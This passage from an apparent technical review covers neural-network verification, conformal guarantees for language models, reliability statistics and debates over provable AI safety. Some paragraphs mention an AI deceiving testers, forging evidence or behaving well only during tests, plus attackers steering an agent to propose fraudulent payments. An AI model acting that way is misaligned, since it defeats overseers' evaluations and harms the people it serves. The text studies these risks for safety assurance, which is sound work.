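Other methods account for rounding, but they handle smaller networks or lose more certificates. Program verifiers can analyse a network's C code directly, including its rounding, but Murray reports that the networks in the benchmark by Manino and colleagues have at most 170,000 parameters and that the verifiers solved few of its problems. ERAN, an older tool that also allows for 32-bit rounding, kept nearly all its certified and correct answers on digits but only 7.3% of them on CIFAR-10, even though Murray's comparison did not fully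 penalise it for rounding.

Engineers can also change the deployment instead of the verifier. If they fix the order of every addition, interval propagation is sound again as long as it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules, as Szász and colleagues proved. They can also convert the network to integer or fixed-point arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't matter as long as nothing overflows. Both options restrict the choice of hardware and software, and a library update that changes the order of addition would silently break the first.

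### The verification competitions of 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their tools each year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. A tool earns points for proving a property or for finding a counterexample, and loses fifteen times as many for a wrong answer.

According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), rounding disrupted the scoring because the same counterexample could violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The organisers published two sets of scores, one requiring an exact violation and the other allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, so some other tools' proofs that the property held were counted as wrong. One tool, NNV, went from 0 wrong answers to 19.

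*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's conventions for judging counterexamples. The input must now meet the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a small tolerance, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make the verdicts reproducible but do not establish which answer is right in borderline cases.

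Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The main track had 3,373 problems, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It carries formulas through the network to bound the outputs, and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with an AI coding tool, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers for it.

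Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample. The winner had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an early prototype with a late bug, had 955. These counts are lower limits on the errors because a false proof normally counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two of the benchmarks reduce this problem, one with known answers and one with counterexamples planted by the designers. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks Lean proofs. Such a proof would still apply only to exact arithmetic unless it also covered rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and three other competitors among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

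People who propose benchmarks often remove problems that are too easy, and they shrink or simplify networks until current tools have a chance of verifying them. The 94% therefore also doesn't measure the share of practical questions that verifiers can answer. This table gives some examples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Small changes to one pixel, several or all leave the class unchanged |
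| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of one brightness step leave the class unchanged |
| Power-grid predictor | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Predicted flows break physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about which turn the network advises |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety conditions hold for every state in a bounded region |
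| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Rewordings of a sentence keep its class |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the number of varying inputs also matters. One benchmark includes networks of up to 67 million parameters with only two inputs. The range of properties is also growing, because the new specification format can describe several networks or several runs of one network. A tool can therefore check that a larger input never produces a smaller output, which, like noninterference, is a property of pairs of runs.

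### The distance to current language models

The two vision transformers are the networks in the table most like a modern language model, since they share its transformer architecture. They have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with an easier one. *PerMIT*'s tests used two Qwen language models as verifiers, and the smaller has 2 billion parameters, about 26,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer.

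For the sentence classifiers, the proof covers only a network of 4,000 parameters, which reads a list of numbers that a language model produces from each sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, so it would still hold if the language model gave a harmful sentence almost the same numbers as a harmless one.

Size may not be the hardest obstacle to verifying language models, since Murray notes that Lipschitz-based certification has reached networks with a billion parameters. Stating a robustness property requires defining a small change to the input and an answer that should stay the same. Many different summaries of a contract are acceptable, however, and inserting the single word "not" into the contract ought to change the result. A language model also generates its answer one piece at a time, using its earlier output as input, so a proof about a whole answer would have to cover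 many steps. Ladner and colleagues describe no benchmark that requires a proof about text generated by a language model, though they cite a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen on methods for verifying large GPT models.

### A robust answer can be wrong

Local robustness requires the network's answer to stay the same, but not to be correct. A network that labels every image a cat is robust everywhere. Murray reports a realistic case, a network that sorts particle-physics events into two classes. In exact arithmetic, the check certified 82.88% of 500,000 test events, but the network classified only 71.91% correctly. Only 62.69% were both certified and correct, so about a quarter of the certificates were for wrong answers.

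Many researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that are both certified and correct. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained specifically for robustness. On CIFAR-10, with a distance of 2 brightness steps, one such network classified 83.54% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.04%. With the same architecture and a stronger guarantee, covering a distance of 8 steps, ordinary accuracy fell to 57.19% and certified accuracy to 35.49%.

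Certified accuracy is measured on a sample of test images. Each proof covers one of those images and its neighbours, so the proofs do not extend to new images. An operator can run the verifier on a new photograph to learn whether the network's answer is stable, but the verifier cannot show that the answer is right because nobody has labelled the photograph. Predicting how often new answers will be right requires a statistical argument and new inputs that resemble the test set.

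One of the competition's traffic-sign networks correctly classified 96.45% of German test images, 88.17% of Belgian ones and 81.50% of Chinese ones. The testers used only sign types that also occur in the German set, yet the error rate on Chinese signs was about five times the rate on German signs. The competition's robustness problems for this network all start from three German images, so proving all of them would give no information about the Chinese signs.

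### Pixel distances and what users need

Users want a sign reader to work despite rain, dirt, shadows and odd angles, but a limit on pixel changes describes these conditions poorly. If a camera movement shifts the image by one pixel, the values along a sharp black-and-white edge can change by 255 steps. The shifted image looks the same to a person, but its distance from the original is far more than 8.

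Images a small distance apart can also have different correct readings. Suppose the bill-paying assistant reads account numbers from scanned invoices, and one invoice has faint print only 6 steps darker than the paper. Changing a 3 to an 8 on that invoice then changes each pixel by at most 6 steps. If the network reads the 3 correctly and is certified robust within 8 steps of that image, the certificate guarantees that it will misread the 8 as a 3.

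This is a requirement gap, and some benchmarks try to narrow it by describing changes that occur in the world. Each attempt moves part of the difficulty somewhere else:

- **Slanted handwriting.** A second neural network generates slanted versions of a digit, and the verifier covers all the versions it can generate within a set range. Real handwriting that the second network cannot produce remains outside the proof.
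- **Camera movement.** The property covers movements of an indoor camera, but the example distances are a hundredth of a millimetre and a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, much less than the vibration of a moving robot.
- **Rewording.** For each sentence, the designers generate variants, convert them to lists of numbers and draw the smallest box around them. A paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning may lie inside it.

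The fit is better when the inputs are physical quantities. The five inputs of ACAS Xu describe the states of the aircraft, so engineers can write rules directly about when the network should advise a turn. But even after a correct advisory, avoiding a collision depends on how the aircraft move and what the network advises next. VNN-COMP covers only single outputs. Sasaki and colleagues report on the 2026 edition of a companion competition for networks that control a moving system, where proofs also need a formal model of that system.

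## Statistical guarantees and the step from a proof to a failure rate

A robustness proof does not predict how often a neural network will be right on new inputs. Some theorems do bound an error rate directly, using a sample of cases with known answers. The best-known method of this kind is split conformal prediction, which works with any neural network and needs no formal model of it.

### Split conformal prediction

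Suppose the bill-paying assistant has to work out which supplier sent an invoice. A neural network gives each supplier a probability, but nobody knows how far to trust these figures. Conformal prediction turns them into a short list that contains the right supplier at least 90% of the time:

1. Collect 99 invoices that the network did not see in training, and record who really sent each one. These are the calibration examples.
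2. Give each invoice a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true supplier. A high score means a bad miss.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.83.
4. For a new invoice, list every supplier whose score would be 0.83 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.17. If the network gives Hollis Plumbing 0.55, Harris Heating 0.30 and everyone else less than 0.17, the list contains those two firms.

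The proof is short. Put the new invoice's true score among the other 99. If all 100 scores come in random order, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The list contains the true supplier exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. (Ties can only raise it.) For n calibration examples and a target error α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

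k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is greater than n, no threshold works. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 calibration examples, and a target of one in a million needs at least 999,999.

The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the 100 cases was equally likely. Independent draws from one operational profile satisfy this assumption. It fails if suppliers redesign their invoices after the calibration, or if a fraudster designs the new invoice to fool the network.

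### Average coverage and individual cases

Coverage is the share of cases in which the list contains the right answer. The theorem guarantees 90% coverage only on average over both new invoices and possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration examples, the true coverage varies from one calibration sample to another with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

The average can also hide large differences between cases. Suppose 80% of invoices are printed and 20% are handwritten, with coverage of 97.5% for the printed ones and 60% for the handwritten ones. The average is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%, as promised, but the right supplier is missing for 40% of handwritten invoices. Calibrating each type separately would give each its own 90% guarantee. This method cannot give a separate guarantee for every invoice, because nobody has a calibration sample for each one.

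A change in the mix then changes the average. If the share of handwritten invoices rises to 60%, coverage falls to 75%, even though the network and the threshold are the same.

The guarantee also need not hold for the subset of cases on which a system acts. If the assistant pays automatically whenever the list contains only one supplier, which happens for half of all invoices, all the permitted errors could fall in that half. One automatic payment in five would then go to the wrong firm.

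### Filtering the claims of a language model

Language models write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list, so researchers apply the method to the claims within an answer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on language models that answer from reference documents. One program splits the answer into claims, and another scores how well the reference supports each one. For each calibration question, the candidate threshold is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, so every claim above it is true. The conformal rule picks one of these candidates, and the system deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below it. If the questions are exchangeable and the target error rate is 10%, the chance that all the remaining claims are true is at least 90%.

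In these experiments, a language model, gpt-5-nano, labeled which claims were true, and the team compared its labels with human ones. The guarantee is therefore about claims that this model would label as true. The team also assumed that retrieval always finds enough material to answer the question, so the tests provide little evidence about searches that miss the right document.

An empty answer counts as true because it contains no false claim. Chen and colleagues found that at high targets the filter often left answers empty or vacuous, and they proposed measures that expose this. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter empties 60% of answers and a quarter of the rest still contain a false claim. The share of answers counted as true is then 60% + 40% × 75% = 90%, which meets a 90% target, but only 75% of the non-empty answers are free of false claims. The filter also cannot add a missing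 fact or correct a wrong one.

In the same study, the guarantee failed when the data shifted or distractors were present. These changes break exchangeability, which the theorem assumes, so the result does not contradict it. The failure matters in practice because an operator can seldom know that next month's questions will resemble the calibration set.

The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) covers eight small language models and four datasets. After calibration, the researchers changed either the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, or the quantization, the number of bits used to store each parameter. Either change can alter the distribution of scores. Tests run at the calibration settings substantially overstated how reliable the systems were under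 other settings. An operator who compresses a model to save money would therefore have to calibrate again.

Calibration sets are often small, too. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes experiments on questions that take several searches to answer, with 30 questions for calibration, 30 for testing and targets of up to 95%. At 95%, the rule selects the largest of the 30 calibration thresholds, so a single question determines how much the filter deletes. The researchers average over 100 ways of splitting the questions, which reduces the effect of any one split, but every split uses the same 60 questions.

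### A bound that depends on reviewers

Conformal prediction takes its error rate from data. The bound in *PerMIT* on shared memories, by contrast, is a theorem in which somebody has to fill in the error rates. The general formula covers the same two routes as before, endorsement and the panel. Suppose an entry needs N endorsements and attackers control f reviewers, while a panel of k reviewers needs m acceptances and attackers hold at most s of its seats. If an honest reviewer catches a harmful entry with probability q, the chance that the entry passes in one attempt is at most

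(1 − q)^(N − f) + P(at least m − s of k − s honest panel members miss it).

With the paper's settings (N = 10, f = 2, k = 31, m = 20 and s = 1), either eight endorsers or at least 19 of 30 panel members must fail. *PerMIT* assumes that q is 60% for both groups and gets a ceiling of 0.896%. The same formula gives the other two rows of this table.

| Assumed detection rate | All eight endorsers miss it | The panel accepts it | Ceiling per attempt |
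|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.39% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| 60% | 0.07% | 0.83% | 0.90% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

If reviewers are ten percentage points worse than assumed, the ceiling is more than eleven times as high. The 60% is an illustrative setting, not a measurement, so 0.896% is a conditional result and should not be read as the risk in a real community. Adding endorsers would not help much because the panel term does not contain N, so at a detection rate of 60% the ceiling never falls below 0.83%. Requiring more acceptances from the panel would lower that figure, but the panel would then reject more harmless entries.

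The ceiling also applies to each attempt separately. If an attacker made 100 independent attempts, each with a probability of success equal to the ceiling, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one would succeed.

Correlation between reviewers is a more basic problem. The formula multiplies the chance of a miss eight times, which is valid only if q holds for each reviewer even after all the earlier ones have missed the harm. Suppose one harmful entry in ten is unrecognisable to every reviewer, and each reviewer independently catches the others two times in three. The average detection rate is 0.9 × 2/3 = 60%, as assumed, but the unrecognisable entries always get through, so the risk is at least 10%. Anyone who put the measured average into the formula would be wrong by a factor of eleven.

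Copies of one language model are likely to share such blind spots, and an attacker could look for them on his own copy. *PerMIT* therefore recommends a mixture of models and users. In its own live communities, however, a single model family wrote and reviewed the entries.

### From an invariant to a failure probability

Invariants such as property I of the bill-paying store come with no error rate at all. To get one, list the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ of the theorem. If the proof is sound and all the assumptions hold, no violation occurs. It follows that whenever a violation does occur, at least one assumption has failed, and so

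P(violation) ≤ P(some assumption fails) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + … + P(Aₙ fails).

The second step holds even if the assumptions tend to fail together, so nobody has to show that they are independent.

The sum usually overstates the chance of a violation, because a broken assumption does not always lead to one. A mislabelled web page does no harm if the assistant never acts on it. Multiplying each term by the chance that a violation follows gives a tighter limit. The table's figures for outdated labels come from the household in the first section, and the rest are invented.

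| Assumption | Failures per million requests | Share that lead to a violation | Violations per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every text gets the right label on arrival | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| The program reads the current label | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Nothing alters a label in storage | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Total | 2,104 | | 452 |

Label errors cause 88% of the violations here. Perfect storage and code would only reduce the total from 452 to 400, whereas halving the label errors would reduce it to 252.

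The breakdown also makes the risk easier to measure. If two labels in a thousand are wrong, someone who checks 10,000 of them by hand will find about 20 errors, without waiting for anyone to lose money. Storage faults are much harder to measure, because it takes about 750,000 trials without a fault to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than four per million.

These rates count only violations of property I. If the user approves a fraudulent invoice or mistypes an account number in another 150 requests per million, the store makes about 600 wrong payments per million, and the theorem does not cover those 150. The rates also describe ordinary use. If an attacker could get his text labelled "trusted" at will, the figure in the first row of the table would be one million. He would still have to break one of the listed assumptions, so the defenders know which assumptions to check.

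The soundness of the proof does not fit into the table because, unlike the correctness of a label, it does not vary from one request to the next. A probability that the proof is sound can only express how strongly somebody believes it. Suppose an assessor sees one chance in 1,000 that the proof is flawed, and thinks that in that case the system would fail on at most one request in 100. Multiplying the two adds at most ten failures per million requests to the estimate.

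### Why tests cannot show very low rates

Ordinary testing can confirm failure rates of a few hundred per million, but some systems need far lower rates. Critical systems in passenger aircraft are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that this requirement is less extravagant than it sounds, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

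The 3/n limit for clean trials also applies to hours of operation, so showing by testing that a system fails at most once in 10⁹ hours would take about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, considers a system with one chance in 10⁹ of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce their first failure.

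Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is even. For even odds that a system will run 10⁹ hours without failing, the observer must either watch it do so for 10⁹ hours first or have a strong reason for confidence before the test begins.

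Finding and fixing bugs is too slow to reach the required failure rate, because the most frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one experimental program, in which six fixes had cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

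The constraint is the number of cases, not the hours of testing. By their formula, a system that receives one input a month but can process it in a tenth of a second could be tested to this level in 16 days. TMA-NM's gate reaches a decision in 1.3 microseconds, so three billion decisions would take little more than an hour. That test would support a claim about the failure rate only if the three billion cases were independent draws from real use and somebody knew the right verdict for each.

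Writing several versions of a program and letting them vote does not help either. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But some cases are hard for everybody. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that tests cannot establish independence for very reliable versions. If two versions were expected to fail together once in 10¹⁰ hours but actually did so once in 10⁷, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

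According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### A tested channel beside one that may be perfect

Multiplying two probabilities is legitimate in one special arrangement. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so the requirement was at most one failure per 1,000 demands (occasions on which the reactor must shut down). The second system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

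Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let a be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and b the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails. A system failure therefore requires that A fails and that B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
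3. Imperfection is a fixed property of B as a whole. Learning that B has a fault somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

Hence

P(system fails) ≤ a × b.

The third step relies on the fact that whether B is perfect does not depend on the demand. It would not work for two tested channels, because if one fails on a demand, the demand is probably a hard one, and the other is more likely to fail too.

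With a = 1/1,000 and b = 1/100, the product is one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance C for causes that could make both channels fail at once, such as a shared misunderstanding of what the system must do. If C is also one in 100,000, the total is about two in 100,000. Showing that rate by testing alone would take around 150,000 demands without a failure, while testing A to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

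The result holds only if either channel can make the system safe by itself and the two share very little machinery. "Perfect" must also mean that B never fails in a way that matters for safety. A valid proof does not establish this, because the specification may be wrong, so the proof is only evidence that b is low. If anyone finds a fault in B, b is 1 and the claim no longer holds.

The numbers a and b must also be known, or the doubts about them must be independent. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the engineers did or did not understand the problem. If they did, a and b are both practically zero. If they did not, a is 2/1,000 and b is 2/100. The averages are still 1/1,000 and 1/100, but the average of the product is 2/100,000, twice the product of the averages. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) describe this dependence between beliefs as the part of the problem that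 the product rule does not solve.

One remedy is to account for the dependence in C, so C must not be too small. British assessors often reject any claim below about one in 10,000 or 100,000, whatever the argument for it. Another remedy, which Littlewood and Rushby take from later work by Littlewood and Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that a is below 1/10,000 and 90% confident that b is, she can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 10⁸. This rule does not assume independence, but here it leaves a 15% doubt about the whole claim.

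In an AI agent, the language model can serve as channel A and a proved memory gate as channel B, since a harmful payment goes out only if the language model proposes it and the gate lets it through. The product improves on a only when the assumptions behind the gate might *never* fail. In the worked example, the gate's labels are wrong in two cases out of 1,000, so the gate is certainly imperfect, b is 1, and the bound is no better than a. Its errors may also coincide with those of the language model, since a disguised text could mislead both. Even when the gate might be perfect, a is the failure probability on random requests. An attacker who can reliably make the language model propose his payment raises a to nearly 1, and the bound rises to about b.

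### Justifying a number for the assumptions

The argument now depends on figures such as b. Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that anyone could use such figures. They argued that it would be hard to assign a probability that a proof is wrong, and that if the proof were wrong, the program's failure rate could still be anything from very high to very low. The 2012 result avoids the second problem by treating an imperfect channel B as useless, so nobody has to estimate how often it would fail. However, the method needs a second, tested channel, which many systems do not have.

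It is harder to say what the probability means, because there is only one program and it is either perfect or not. Littlewood and Rushby suggest treating the program as a random draw from all the programs that similar teams might write for the same problem with the same methods, so that b is the share of imperfect ones. People could then in principle estimate b from a track record, though Littlewood and Strigini had already worked out how little a track record proves. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the observer began with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Bringing b down to 1/100 therefore takes 98 successes in a row on comparable projects. No accepted measure of "comparable" exists, and a project counts as a success only if someone can tell that its product is perfect. The faults found in seL4, CompCert and the AWS library do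 not provide such a record, because nobody drew those projects at random or knows how many faults remain.

Littlewood and Rushby concede that there is no experience in assessing such probabilities, but they consider values between 1/100 and 1/10,000 credible. They point to aircraft software, whose service record is consistent with much of it having no critical faults. That record is reasonable evidence for small, stable programs written under strict rules, but weak evidence for an agent whose language model, tools and memory software change every few months.

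Clean operation can strengthen the case, and here a prior belief in perfection makes a real difference. Suppose an assessor gives even odds that a system is perfect, and that otherwise it fails on each request with probability p. After n requests without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is

p(1 − p)ⁿ ÷ (1 + (1 − p)ⁿ).

A small p makes failure on the next request unlikely, and a large p would probably have caused a failure already. The expression is greatest when p is about 1.28/n, where it is about 0.28/n. After 3,000 requests without a failure, the chance of failure on the next is therefore at most about one in 11,000, whatever p is. If the assessor had begun 99% sure of perfection, the limit would be about one in 800,000.

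A good proof can justify the higher starting figure in such a calculation, but the assessor still has to account for everything the proof leaves out, such as the labels, the hardware and the wording of the specification. The calculation also assumes that future requests resemble past ones. When the target is very low, the result depends mostly on the assessor's initial belief. To reach one in 10⁹ after 10,000 clean requests, she would have to start with a doubt of less than about three in 100,000.

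Littlewood and Strigini also raised an objection that better proof tools do not remove. A proof concerns a description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Engineers in other fields cover this difference with a safety margin, for example by making a beam stronger than the calculation requires. Software has no general equivalent, because it often has no quantity like load to which a margin could be added. Partial exceptions include Murray's allowance for rounding errors and a rule that demands three independent confirmations where two would do, but nobody has proposed such a margin for a wrong specification.

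The objections are weaker for assumptions that vary from request to request, because people can sample labels, reviewers' decisions or displayed texts and count the errors. The resulting error rate has the same limits as any other measured failure rate.

Someone has to be responsible for arguing that the remaining assumptions hold. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for writing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its argument for a machine-learning component explicitly assumes that the component was given the right safety requirements, and it leaves the evidence for this to the safety case of the whole system. Similarly, a team could list correct labels as an assumption in its proof of property I, and the people who run the inbox and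 the browser would then have to supply the measured error rate.

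## Arguments over guarantees for AI in the physical world

People can sample labels and displayed texts to find out how often an assumption about them fails, but this is harder for an assumption about what a new virus does to a human body. Some researchers nevertheless want mathematical guarantees about the effects of AI systems on the physical world, while others think nobody can provide them. The dispute began over ordinary programs.

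### The program-verification debate

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program verification was bound to fail. They said mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to others and use the result. They argued that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to read, so people cannot come to trust them in the same way.

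Lamport, in a note on his *Letter to the Editor* of the same year, credits the paper with excellent observations but objects to the choice it offered. One side was sensible engineering without any verification, and the other was an unrealistic view of verification that only its most naive proponents held. (He concedes that there were quite a few of them.)

Proof assistants have since answered part of the argument, because a small kernel now checks the proofs and many people have examined the kernel. But people still need to read the specifications, and too few had read the faulty definitions in the AWS library.

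As Krentsel and colleagues summarise it, Brian Cantwell Smith argued in 1985 that correctness within a formal model cannot establish that the model adequately represents the world. The philosopher James Fetzer gave the objection a logical form in 1988. A theorem about a program on paper can be certain because the program is a mathematical object, but running it is a physical process, which people know about only through observation. Fetzer therefore concluded that no proof can guarantee what a machine will do. For example, a proof that a program adds two numbers correctly cannot rule out a failing transistor.

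Many computer scientists were furious with Fetzer. One letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused him of misrepresenting the field, saying that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Ladkin's *Fetzer* (2019) briefly refutes the claim that nobody can verify a running program. If the specification is a tautology, which no behaviour could violate, a one-step proof shows that every program meets it on any hardware. This defeats the claim as literally stated but does little damage to Fetzer's argument, because whether a running program meets a specification that rules out any behaviour depends on the hardware.

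The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. In an online exchange, Fetzer and his critic Charlie Martin agreed on the central distinction between deductive and inductive knowledge (Fetzer and Martin, 1990). Fetzer wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and Martin said that the field had already known about the distinction. In a later message, Ladkin praises John Dobson and Brian Randell's reply for separating a property of a program from what people know about that property and how confident they are, a difference he says still confuses people.

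### The case for proof as a control on AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives proof a much larger role. An AI system more capable than its overseers might deceive testers, manipulate officials or forge evidence, but it could not prove a false theorem. Proofs are also easy to check, and one checker for the Metamath language has about 300 lines of code. People could therefore use a design from an AI system they do not trust if the design comes with a proof that it meets their specification.

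Software that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code. Tegmark and Omohundro want computer chips that run only this code, and devices such as drones that check a proof before they act. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it by drone. Under their scheme, the design program would output nothing without a proof of safety, the chips would not run uncertified programs, the synthesiser would not make the DNA and the drones would not take off. The attackers would have to defeat all these checks.

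Under the scheme, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI systems would extract these and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs, so nobody would have to verify a large language model. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think neural networks get their power from how they learn rather than how they run. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubts that explicit code will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro have a different worry, that a system may need human-level intelligence to turn its own knowledge into code, in which case this approach could come too late. They place more hope in a separate AI system that analyses the first one's network.

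They call proof the "only" path to controllable AI, based on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that whatever is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so they argue that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable attacker may find it.

This is correct for a fully described finite machine, because listing every reachable state would either prove the property or reveal a violation. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so the list may be impossible to produce, and a safe system may have no proof short enough for anyone to find. The argument also applies only to the machine as described. seL4 had a proof of confidentiality, but Spectre still broke that confidentiality through processor behaviour that the description omitted.

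### Rice's theorem

Other critics doubt that proofs about advanced AI are possible at all. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes the intuition that proving any "non-trivial property" of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. This resembles Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

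The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever orders an unauthorised payment. Take any program Q that orders no payments, and build a program P that runs Q and then orders an unauthorised one. P orders that payment exactly when Q finishes. The checker could therefore decide whether Q ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

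Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but a particular program can still have a proof, and the bill-paying store has one with four short steps. A safe computer can refuse any program that arrives without a valid proof, since checking a given proof always finishes, so it does not need a verdict on every program. It will also refuse some harmless programs. Omohundro responds to objections about undecidability by saying that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary software if they design their systems to be verifiable.

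Language models are hard to verify because an exhaustive search would be too large and there is no specification to check them against, not because of the theorem. A single pass through a neural network of fixed size, with a limit on the length of its input, is a finite calculation, so exhaustive search could in principle settle any precise question about it.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

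Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put forward a broader and more careful proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 authors. A "guaranteed safe" system needs three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

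The world model is thus a very ambitious environment model. The guarantee may be a proof that no violation occurs or an upper limit on the probability of one. If neither is available, it may be an estimate of such a limit that converges as the verifier uses more computing power.

Supporters of formal guarantees argue that testing is weak evidence of safety. A self-driving car's accident record may become a poor guide once human drivers get used to such cars and behave more aggressively around them. An AI system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point to bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, but it is weaker support for proof because bridge engineers also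 rely on measured material strengths and safety margins.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models verified as sound abstractions of physical law rank above those. The top level uses no world model and instead requires the specification to hold in every possible world.

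Predicting what people will do is especially hard. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could allow a set of behaviours for each person, so that the verifier must show the system is safe under all of them. *PerMIT* similarly treats its language model as an arbitrary function. This works when safety does not depend on the person's choice. But if users may approve any payment, no one can prove that fraudsters never get paid.

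Writing the specification can be equally hard. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Designers can use a measurable proxy for harm, but a powerful optimiser may satisfy the proxy and still cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend starting with tasks that are easy to specify, such as ensuring that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials.

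### DNA, human bodies and the laws of physics

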